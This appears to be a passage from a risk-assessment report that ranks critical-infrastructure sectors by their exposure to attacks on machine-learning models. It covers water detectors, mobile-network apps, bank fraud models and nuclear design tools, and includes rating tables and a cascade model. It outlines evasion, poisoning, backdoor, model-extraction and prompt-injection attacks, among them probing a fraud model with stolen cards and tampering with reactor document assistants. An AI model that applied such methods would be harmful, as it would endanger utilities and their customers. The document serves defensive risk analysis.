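Water companies use models to find leaks, predict demand and detect intrusions. These models only advise, so an attacker's best use of them is to hide sabotage, either by evasion or by poisoning the data for the next retraining. Tanks and reservoirs give operators hours to respond, staff can turn many valves by hand, and laboratories test the water independently of the control system. Intruders can get in without deceiving a model, as they did in 2026, so a detector is mainly useful for discovering them afterwards. In the SANS survey, dedicated OT detection platforms found 38% of incidents and human operators noticed 20%. If such a platform relies on a learned model, evasion could disable a plant's most productive means of detection.

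Mobile networks give models more control. In the open networks described by Gajjar and colleagues, apps change radio settings within a second and switch cells off without waiting for a person. These apps are exposed to evasion attacks through the shared database. They are also exposed to poisoning, because traffic from customers' phones can become training data. An operator can limit the damage by disabling a faulty app and returning to fixed settings. A slower connection is seldom dangerous in itself, but emergency calls and the monitoring of power grids also depend on these networks. It is unclear how many operators have given models this much control.

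Banks use models to block suspicious payments and to decide who gets credit, often with no person involved in individual decisions. Customers have to be able to send these models inputs, so the models are most exposed to evasion and model extraction. A criminal with a supply of stolen cards can try small payments, watch which ones the bank refuses and learn what the model allows. Outsiders seldom get the chance to test an anomaly detector in a plant this way. Payment limits, delays and refunds contain most losses, and the harm is rarely physical. The case with the best evidence, the face-recognition fraud against a tax authority, comes from a neighbouring sector. A model that controlled a large volume of trading could do much wider damage than one that approves card payments.

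Nuclear power has the widest gap between present and planned use of machine learning. The assistants on sale to existing plants answer questions about documents, so the most relevant attacks are prompt injection and tampering with the document collection. Either would result in bad advice to an engineer. Separate protection systems, which do not use the assistant, shut the reactor down if temperature or pressure passes a limit.

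New reactor designs would change this. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, explain that advanced and small modular reactors will have to support remote and autonomous operation. A control system would classify an event, such as the failure of a coolant pump, and then choose a response. The project started from six attack scenarios in an earlier paper, including poisoning, a backdoor and the evasion of an access control system. Teams at two universities each built a working attack on a research prototype, in some cases causing the model to misclassify events in the reactor. The models did not come from a commercial plant, but the attacks show that evasion and poisoning would become relevant to reactor control if the industry builds such systems.

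An attack could also come years before a plant opens. One part of KINAITICS dealt with altered inputs to the simulation programs that engineers use to design nuclear facilities and calculate the uncertainty in the results. The altered data could make safety margins too small, though independent design reviews give engineers many chances to find the error. This is closer to ordinary data tampering than to an attack on a learned model.

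### Ratings and the evidence for them

The table shows these judgements as ratings from 1 to 3, and a higher number always means more exposure. "Measured" means researchers tested the point on real equipment or on professionals doing their usual work. "Inferred" means the rating follows from simulations or from how the models and equipment work. "Unknown" means the value is assumed, with little evidence behind it. The best-fitting attack is inferred in every row.

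| Sector | Best-fitting attack | Reliance | Reachability | Severity | Weakness of fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Evasion through outside data | 2, inferred | 2, inferred | 3, inferred | 2, inferred |
| Road transport | Evasion through the camera | 3, inferred | 3, measured | 2, inferred | 3, inferred |
| Health | Altered scans or a compromised model | 2, inferred | 2, measured | 2, inferred | 2, measured |
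| Water | Evasion or poisoning of a detector | 1, unknown | 2, inferred | 2, inferred | 2, inferred |
| Telecommunications | Evasion or poisoning of network apps | 2, inferred | 2, inferred | 2, inferred | 1, inferred |
| Finance | Evasion and model extraction | 3, inferred | 3, inferred | 1, inferred | 1, unknown |
| Nuclear power | Prompt injection | 1, inferred | 1, inferred | 3, inferred | 1, inferred |

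Only 3 of the 28 ratings are based on measurements, and these cover only a few car models, one hospital's network and small groups of radiologists. None of the severity ratings are based on measurements, because there is no confirmed attack on a model in a working utility, hospital or transport system.

### Shared suppliers and failures that spread

Rating each sector separately does not account for suppliers that many organisations share. Suppose 20 water companies each have a 5% chance per year that someone compromises their detector. An average of one company a year will have a compromised detector, whether or not they share a supplier. But if they all use the same supplier, all 20 detectors will be compromised together in 5% of years, which is practically impossible with separate, independent suppliers. The companies would then be unable to lend each other staff and equipment, and a regulator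 comparing their results would see nothing unusual about any one company.

The SANS survey suggests how hard it would be to leave such a supplier. Asked to imagine that their main automation vendor had vanished, 58% of respondents expected their operations to stop within a year, and 10% thought they could continue indefinitely. Hinton reports that 42% said changing vendors would take one to three years, and 28% said three to five. The question was about automation in general, but it bears on machine learning because vendors have begun to build models into their controllers. A company that cannot replace the controller may have to keep the model too, unless the vendor provides a way to switch it off.

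Failures also spread between sectors. Telephone masts need electricity, and grid operators need communications to see what their network is doing. Let *p* be the share of electricity service lost and *c* the share of communications lost, and suppose that

*p* = *p₀* + 0.1*c*,

*c* = *c₀* + 0.5*p*,

where *p₀* and *c₀* are the losses that the attack causes directly. The factors 0.1 and 0.5 are invented for illustration. An attack that removes 20% of electricity service ends with about 21% of electricity and 11% of communications lost. An attack that removes 20% of communications ends with about 21% of communications lost but only 2% of electricity. The same direct damage therefore costs more when it starts in the sector on which others depend more heavily, and this is the main reason for giving energy a 3 for severity.

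The harm to other sectors also depends on how long an outage lasts. A hospital with a generator loses almost nothing in the first hours of a blackout, and a phone mast with batteries may keep working for several hours. A wrong forecast that causes a one-hour outage may harm few other sectors, while an outage of several days harms nearly all of them. Backup power in one sector also reduces the damage from an attack on another, so hospital generators limit the harm from an attack on a load-forecasting model.

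### Which rankings survive a change of weights

Each sector's score is a weighted average of its four ratings. Changing the weights can change the order of the sectors, as it does for threats within a single plant. The first score column in the table weights all four ratings equally. Each of the other score columns gives one rating 70% of the weight and the other three 10% each.

| Sector | Equal weights | Mostly reliance | Mostly reachability | Mostly severity | Mostly fallback |
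|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road transport | 2.75 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Energy | 2.25 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Health | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Finance | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Water | 1.75 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Telecommunications | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

A sector rated at least as high as another on every part cannot rank below it, whatever weights are chosen. On these ratings, road transport and energy therefore never rank below health, water or telecommunications. Road transport also never ranks below finance, and energy never ranks below nuclear power.

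Whether road transport or energy ranks higher depends on the weights. Transport is one point higher on three parts and energy is one point higher on severity, so transport leads as long as severity has less than half the total weight. A road safety agency and a ministry planning for a national emergency could reasonably disagree about how much weight severity should have. Finance and nuclear power have the least stable rankings. Finance comes second when reachability or reliance dominates, but when severity dominates it falls to last and nuclear power rises from last to second.

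Nuclear power's rise also shows a weakness in weighted averages. A reactor with no models would still score highly for severity, although nobody could harm it by attacking a model. Multiplying the ratings fixes this, provided that a sector without models gets 0 for reliance, because its product is then 0. Road transport and energy keep the top two places under multiplication, with scores of 54 and 24, followed by health with 16, finance with 9, water and telecommunications with 8 each, and nuclear power with 3.

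The ratings are less certain than the arithmetic. If road transport's reachability rating were only 2, because most altered signs fail, it would still lead with equal weights. If its fallback rating were also 2, it would tie with energy. Water's position is the most likely to change with better data, because its reliance rating of 1 is an assumption. If a survey of water companies supported a rating of 3, water would rise from near the bottom to tie with energy for second.
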